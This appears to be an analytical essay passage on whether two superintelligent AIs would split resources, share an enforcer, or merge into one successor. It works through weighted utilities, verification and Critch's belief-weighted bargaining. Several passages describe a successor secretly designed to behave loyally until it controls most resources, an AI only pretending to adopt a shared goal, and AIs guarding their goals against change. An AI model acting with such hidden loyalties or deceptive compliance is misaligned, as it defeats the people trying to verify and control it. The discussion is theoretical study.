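By the definitions used here, a split with an enforcer still counts as a split, because both parties continue to exist and pursue their own goals. For example, the paperclip maker still makes only paperclips under a nightwatchman.

Yet the parties have given up the ability to fight, which an unguarded split leaves them. One agent, or one set of identical agents, now has the final say over the use of force in both shares. Bostrom calls any form of agency that can solve all major coordination problems a singleton. It could be a single dominant AI or a set of norms with effective means of enforcing itself. A nightwatchman in every colony would fit this definition. On this view, the parties have divided everything except their armed forces, which they have merged.

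How separate the parties remain depends on what the enforcer does. If it only guards the borders, they remain almost entirely separate. If it also enforces contracts, collects taxes and changes its own rules after a vote, it makes more and more choices about how to use the resources, and each must balance one party's goal against the other's. At some point the enforcer is pursuing a combination of both goals, and the parties are more like parts of it than separate agents it serves.

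A narrow enforcer also requires less agreement between its builders than a full merger does. They have to agree on borders and a list of prohibited acts, but not on how to weigh a paperclip against a thumbtack in every decision. A narrow enforcer requires nearly as much trust, however, because if it is strong enough to stop either party, it could also take everything from both.

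## Whether merging goals is more stable than splitting resources

A shared enforcer can disarm two parties, but they still want different things. A merger removes that difference by replacing the parties with a single successor. In Alexander's version, the successor makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) gave an earlier and more exact account. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses that occur when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Two AIs could avoid agency costs as well by building a third AI that wants exactly what they agreed it should want. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might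 voluntarily merge into a single agent.

### How a merger would work

The parties first agree on a goal. In Dai's version, this is a weighted average of their utility functions, which are formulas that score every possible outcome. They build the successor, and each party checks that it will pursue the agreed goal. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it and shut themselves down.

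The two superintelligences could build the successor where both can watch and hand over their resources gradually. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40, and at every step each hands over the same fraction of its starting amount. If A backs out after a tenth of the transfer, it has 54 units, while B and the successor together have 46. If it backs out halfway, it has 30 and they have 70. Backing out therefore gets less attractive to A with every step, as long as the successor would side with B.

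If the successor secretly works for B, then halfway through the same transfer A has 30 units and faces an enemy with 70. A gradual transfer protects each party against the other changing its mind, but not against a corrupt successor, so A has to find any corruption early.

Distance makes a merger harder to verify. If one party holds the Milky Way and the other holds Andromeda, each has to install copies of the successor in its own galaxy, and each must wait 2.5 million years to learn what the other has done. Two parties in one solar system could watch each other install the copies.

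### What the parties would gain

Once both parties have handed everything over to the successor, they have no border to guard, and it can use the resources that would have gone into arms. No rival remains that could outgrow the other and then break the deal, and the successor can use whichever party's methods work best. The successor would also be undivided against outsiders, as Alexander noted, whereas two allies might each hope the other would do most of the fighting, or one might make a separate peace.

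He also says a merged agent could use every resource for whatever it suits best, without having to trade. To see how much this is worth, suppose half of each party's land suits making clips and the other half tacks. Each unit of land yields two of the product it suits or one of the other.

If they split the land and don't trade, A makes 60 clips on its 30 units of clip land and 30 on its 30 units of tack land, for a total of 90. B makes 60 tacks in the same way. Now suppose they merge, and the successor maximizes

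0.6 × clips + 0.4 × tacks

A unit of clip land adds 1.2 to this score if it is used for clips and 0.4 if it is used for tacks, so the successor makes clips there. A unit of tack land adds 0.6 if it is used for clips and 0.8 if it is used for tacks, so the successor makes tacks there. With 50 units of each kind of land, the successor makes 100 clips and 100 tacks, and both parties get more than they would from the split.

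### Why the weights don't give a 60-40 mix

The successor in this example makes equal numbers of clips and tacks, although its goal weights them 0.6 and 0.4. It would do the same with any weight for A between one-third and two-thirds. Above two-thirds, clips are worth more even on tack land, so the successor makes 150 clips and no tacks. A tiny increase in A's weight near two-thirds can therefore leave B with no tacks.

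Weights also have no meaning until the parties agree on units. If they count tacks in pairs and give each pair a weight of 0.4, the successor makes only clips. The parties would have to negotiate over the outcome they expect and then derive the weights that produce it.

Adding up goals in this way has a solid justification. Critch and Russell (2017) describe in *Servant of Many Masters* a theorem by Harsanyi about an agent that serves two parties with the same beliefs. If the agent's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off, then it maximizes some weighted sum of the two utility functions. But the theorem doesn't identify a fair policy. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine serving only the first party is also Pareto-optimal.

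In the example, the best available combinations lie on two straight lines, one from 150 clips and no tacks to 100 of each, and the other from there to 150 tacks and no clips. Maximizing a weighted sum of clips and tacks normally leads to one of the three corners. It can never single out a point partway along a line, because either one end of the line has the highest sum or every point on it has the same sum.

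The combination that best fits the promised mix is 112.5 clips and 75 tacks, which lies partway along a line of possible outputs. It is exactly 60-40 and gives each party 25 percent more than the split would. A successor that weights clips at exactly two-thirds and tacks at exactly one-third would be willing to produce this, but it would be just as willing to produce 150 clips and no tacks.

One fix is to give the successor diminishing returns, so that each clip it makes counts for less than the last. The table compares a plain weighted sum of the two outputs with a weighted sum of their logarithms.

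| A's weight | Clips and tacks from the plain sum | Clips and tacks from the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| 0.7 | 150 and 0 | 105 and 90 |
| 0.75 | 150 and 0 | 112.5 and 75 |
| 0.9 | 150 and 0 | 135 and 30 |

The logarithms remove the sudden jump, but they make the successor more cautious than either parent. It would refuse an even chance of doubling both outputs or cutting both to 40 percent. Both parents would have accepted, because each cares only about the average number of clips or tacks. Critch suggests curving the straight-line utility functions only slightly, so that the parties lose very little.

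The parties could instead give the successor a fixed quota, telling it to make as much as possible in a ratio of three clips to two tacks. This produces the 112.5 clips and 75 tacks, but it exposes each party to the other's bad luck. If tacks turn out to be ten times as hard to make as expected, the successor has to use most of the land for tacks to keep the ratio, and it makes only about 21 clips and 14 tacks. A successor maximizing the weighted sum with a weight of 0.6 would instead make 150 clips and no tacks. Under a split, A would still make 90 clips and B would make 6 tacks, because bad luck with one product doesn't change who owns what.

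A lottery also works, such as one that gives the successor a 75 percent chance of making 100 of each product and a 25 percent chance of making only clips, for an average of 112.5 clips and 75 tacks. B would want to back out if it lost the draw, so the successor should hold the lottery after it has taken control. The machine in Critch's model likewise makes its random choice once, at the start, and keeps to it.

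A cruder lottery would give A a 60 percent chance of owning everything and B a 40 percent chance. On average, that would yield 90 clips and 60 tacks, the same as the split. If both parties were risk-neutral, the lottery's only advantage over the split would be that it ends the rivalry.

### Trust at signing and trust afterwards

A party that misjudged its rival can still defend itself after a split, because it keeps its own strength, but after a merger neither party has any separate strength. Merging parties therefore have to detect every important flaw before the handover, because afterwards only the successor can correct one, and a successor with a hidden loyalty would not want to.

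Dai thought the parties could manage this check because each has to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. He considered this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, since that AI could show its rival a fake copy. Two parties that build a successor together can inspect each part as they add it.

But the successor has to be as capable as its parents, or it will waste what they give it. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that an agent can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself, whether it is cooperating with a rival or designing its own successor. A design made to be easy to inspect might reduce the problem, but a successor simple enough to check completely might be too weak to take over from its parents.

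A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to find if it had no effect until the handover was over. B could design the successor to serve both goals faithfully until it controls 95 percent of the resources, and then to make only tacks. Testing the successor while it controls almost nothing would not reveal this unless the testers could convince it that the handover had already happened.

How certain A must be of the successor's loyalty depends on what A gives up by merging. If a loyal successor would make 112.5 clips, a disloyal one would make none, and a split would yield 90, A should merge only if it puts the chance of disloyalty below 20 percent. If a loyal successor would make 100 clips, the limit is 10 percent. Savings on arms would raise these limits, and so would any chance that the split later collapses.

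That last point matters over long periods. If a split has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down per century, as in the earlier example, its total risk takes about 10,500 years to match that of a merger with a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw. Even a fairly risky merger could therefore be safer in the long run, unless the risk to the split kept falling.

The victim of a breached split might lose a few star systems, while a disloyal successor takes everything. An honest mistake in designing the successor could also be permanent. Critch warns that without a good theory of how a machine should reason about copies and simulations of itself, the parties might unwittingly build a successor that others can extort. A separate party that discovered such a weakness could redesign itself, but the merged agent would have to recognize the weakness in its own reasoning.

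After a merger, the successor still has to keep both halves of its goal as it learns and spreads across many galaxies. Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to turn their goals into explicit utility functions and protect them from change. If he is right, an honest successor would guard its mixed goal because it would regard a future that neglected either half as worse. A party to a split protects its own goal in the same way, but that goal gives it no reason to protect its rival's share.

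### When the parties predict different things

Harsanyi's result assumes that both parties have the same beliefs. Critch studied what happens when their beliefs differ. In his main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one. Neither cares about the color.

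If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, although they can't both be right about the cake's color. A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one-third, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives everything to Alice if her weight is higher.

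In general, a Pareto-optimal successor that has made an observation o has to choose the action that maximizes

wA × PA(o) × (A's expected utility) + wB × PB(o) × (B's expected utility)

where wA and wB are the weights at signing, and PA(o) and PB(o) are the probabilities that A and B gave to that observation in advance. It uses A's beliefs to work out A's expected utility and B's beliefs to work out B's. This follows from what the parties want when they sign. Each counts a possible future only as much as it expects that future to happen, so each gladly gives up influence in futures it considers unlikely in exchange for influence in those it expects.

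Dai had proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. In the cake example, the average belief is that red and green are equally likely. A robot that used this average belief and weighted the two goals equally would always cut the cake in half, and both players would miss the better deal.

For the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker, this means a single observation could overturn a 60-40 merger. Suppose the successor observes something that A had considered 80 percent likely and B only 20 percent. The weights go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.08, which gives A about 86 percent of the total weight. That is above two-thirds, so the successor makes only clips from then on. If it observes the opposite, A's weight falls to 27 percent and the successor makes only tacks. Both parties would welcome these possible shifts when they sign, because each expects an average of 120 of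 its own product instead of 100.

Small disagreements also add up. Suppose A correctly gives some recurring event a 60 percent chance each time, while B gives it 50 percent. After about 200 chances for the event to occur, A's weight will typically have risen from 60 to 99 percent.

Critch and Russell note that a contract like this works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after they know who won the bets. If a split transferred territory to the better predictor, the loser would still have weapons and a reason to use them. After a completed merger, the loser no longer exists as a separate agent, and the successor has no wish to undo the change. Agents that merge can therefore keep promises that agents splitting resources could not. The result may still seem odd to an observer, because an agent can lose its whole future by being wrong about something as minor as the color of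 a cake.

Two superintelligences might have few disagreements left to bet on if they shared what they knew before merging. Critch assumes instead that they already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He doesn't settle how they could trade information, but suggests that one might give up some weight in the merged goals in exchange for the other's evidence. His setup also gives each party reasons to lie, for example by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal.

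In a later forum discussion, Dai doubted that Critch's problem would persist. He expected AIs that can merge to choose decision-making methods that combine cleanly, much as theorists already look for methods that an agent would not want to change by rewriting itself. He thought one existing proposal might have this property, but said he hadn't spent much time on the question.

### Goals that can't be added up

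A weighted sum needs a number from each party for every outcome, and some agents may be unable to supply one because their preferences are incomplete. This means that for some pairs of options, they neither prefer one nor consider the two exactly equal. *Why Not Subagents?* explains this by treating an agent as a pair of subagents who choose pizza toppings together. Either subagent can veto a swap, so the agent accepts a new topping only if both prefer it to the current one.

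Suppose one subagent prefers mushroom pizza and the other prefers pepperoni, so the agent won't swap either for the other. Giving the two pizzas the same score doesn't capture these preferences. The agent also won't swap pepperoni for mushroom with extra cheese, so mushroom with extra cheese would need the same score as pepperoni, and therefore the same score as plain mushroom. But both subagents like extra cheese, so the agent would swap plain mushroom for mushroom with extra cheese.

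Suppose the thumbtack maker, B, cares about both the number of tacks and their beauty but has no rate of exchange between them. It can't say whether a trillion ugly tacks are better than a million beautiful ones, so the parties can't calculate "0.4 times B's utility". They could build a successor that served each of B's concerns separately, but they would first have to choose a weight for each, which B itself can't do.

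B can still judge a share of territory. It prefers 50 units to 40 because it can do anything with 50 that it could do with 40, and use the other 10 to make more tacks and more beautiful ones. Under a split, B never has to explain its goal to A or even settle it, which is an advantage for agents whose goals are complicated or still developing.

But the same agent may be a poor treaty partner. The bargaining range depends on how each party compares its share with a war, and B may not rank a guaranteed 40 units against a 40 percent chance of everything. A then can't calculate how far the balance can shift before B attacks. Inconsistent preferences are worse, because if B prefers treaty X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it will want to replace whichever one it signs.

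*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences won't stay that way, because their subagents can all gain by making contracts with one another that fill in the missing preferences. An agent might then be ready to merge by the time it met a rival. In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that the argument considers only agents that look at each trade separately and let any subagent veto it. Such an agent can miss out on a mushroom pizza with extra cheese if it has to accept pepperoni first. An agent that planned ahead might avoid this loss and still have incomplete preferences.

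Other critics on internet forums have raised more basic objections. One wrote that there is no way to combine utility functions. Another argued that an advanced AI could behave as if it had a utility function even though its goals were encoded in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals and build a successor that maximized a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some AIs' goals might be too entangled with the rest of their thinking to isolate, but he expected other AIs with separable goals to be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge, coordinate better and outcompete the rest. He also argued that AI designers can explore far more kinds of minds than biological evolution did, and that some of those minds are bound to be much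 better than humans at coordinating.

The competition argument is convincing for a world with many AIs, but less so for a world with only two. If the last two superintelligences both have entangled goals, no rival with more easily merged goals is left to displace them. His reply also assumes that the isolated parts would still give sensible scores when a different mind used them to judge situations that neither parent AI had encountered.

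The paperclip maker can agree to a merger and still value paperclips, which answers the further objection that no agent would voluntarily change its own goal. It builds the successor to get 112.5 clips instead of 90, just as it might build a factory to get more.

Agents can also be combined in ways other than a weighted sum. Lee, Kondor and Ngo, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes. They prove that averaging these probabilities can't make every member of a group strictly better off by their measure. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the probabilities together with suitable weights, can do so if there are at least three outcomes. For example, if one agent gives three outcomes 60, 10 and 30 percent and another gives them 10, 60 and 30, averaging yields 35, 35 and 30. Logarithmic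 pooling with equal weights yields about 31, 31 and 38, so the outcome that both find acceptable gets the highest probability. The theory is about neural networks and doesn't cover how two rivals could hand over their resources safely.

Directly opposed goals remain a problem for weighted sums. Suppose A wants as many tacks as possible and B wants as few as possible. If A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's has 0.4, each tack adds a net 0.2 to the score, so the successor fills the universe with tacks. A split would at least let B keep its 40 units free of tacks.

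### Between a split and a merger

Trade across a border can provide much of the benefit of a merger. In the clip and tack example, A could give B 20 units of tack land in exchange for 20 units of clip land. A would then have 50 units of clip land and 10 of tack land, enough for 110 clips, and B would have 40 units of tack land, enough for 80 tacks. No merger could give either party more without giving the other less. The parties make the exchange only once, and each keeps the same amount of land, so the balance of power doesn't change if both kinds of land are equally useful for making weapons.

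After that trade, A has much less reason to merge. Judging by output alone, it would give up 110 clips for 112.5 only if it put the chance of a disloyal successor below about 2 percent. If guarding the border took a tenth of its output, that limit would rise to 12 percent. The case for merging then depends more on arms and the fear of a later war than on using resources efficiently.

The swap is this simple because the best use of each piece of land never changes. If the best use of each star changed every few centuries, the parties would have to keep trading, with all the bargaining and secrecy that Dai hoped to avoid. Most of those trades might be impossible for rivals millions of light years apart.

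Alternatively, the parties could remain separate but adopt the same goal. Dai suggests this for minds that can change themselves but can't merge. Each would rewrite itself to pursue the combined goal, so neither would have a reason to attack. They would need to verify the change, perhaps with help from a trusted third party, and Dai saw that this is a problem when only two minds are left. If A rewrites itself honestly and B only pretends to, A will use part of its share for tacks while B uses none of its share for clips. But A will still have its own territory and weapons, so it will lose less than it would to a disloyal successor.

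The parties could also write the split into the goals of a single successor, telling it to use 60 units of land for clips and 40 for tacks and to choose the most suitable land for each. In the example, this yields the same 110 clips and 80 tacks as the swap. The successor would have no border to guard, and clips would not lose land if tacks suddenly became harder to make. B would not have to quantify the beauty of its tacks, since the successor could run B's 40 units as B would have run them. The instructions would also have to cover how to divide new galaxies and what to do when both kinds of production need the same scarce material. The parties would still need as much trust at signing as in any other merger.

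Two parties that lack such trust could merge a small part of their holdings first. If each put a tenth of its land under a joint successor and the successor proved disloyal, A would lose 6 of its 60 units and could still defend the rest. They could choose distant galaxies from which nothing can return, so a disloyal successor could never threaten either party's home. But good behavior by the small successor would be weak evidence that a larger one would be loyal, because a disloyal successor would have a strong reason to behave well until the parties trusted it with more.
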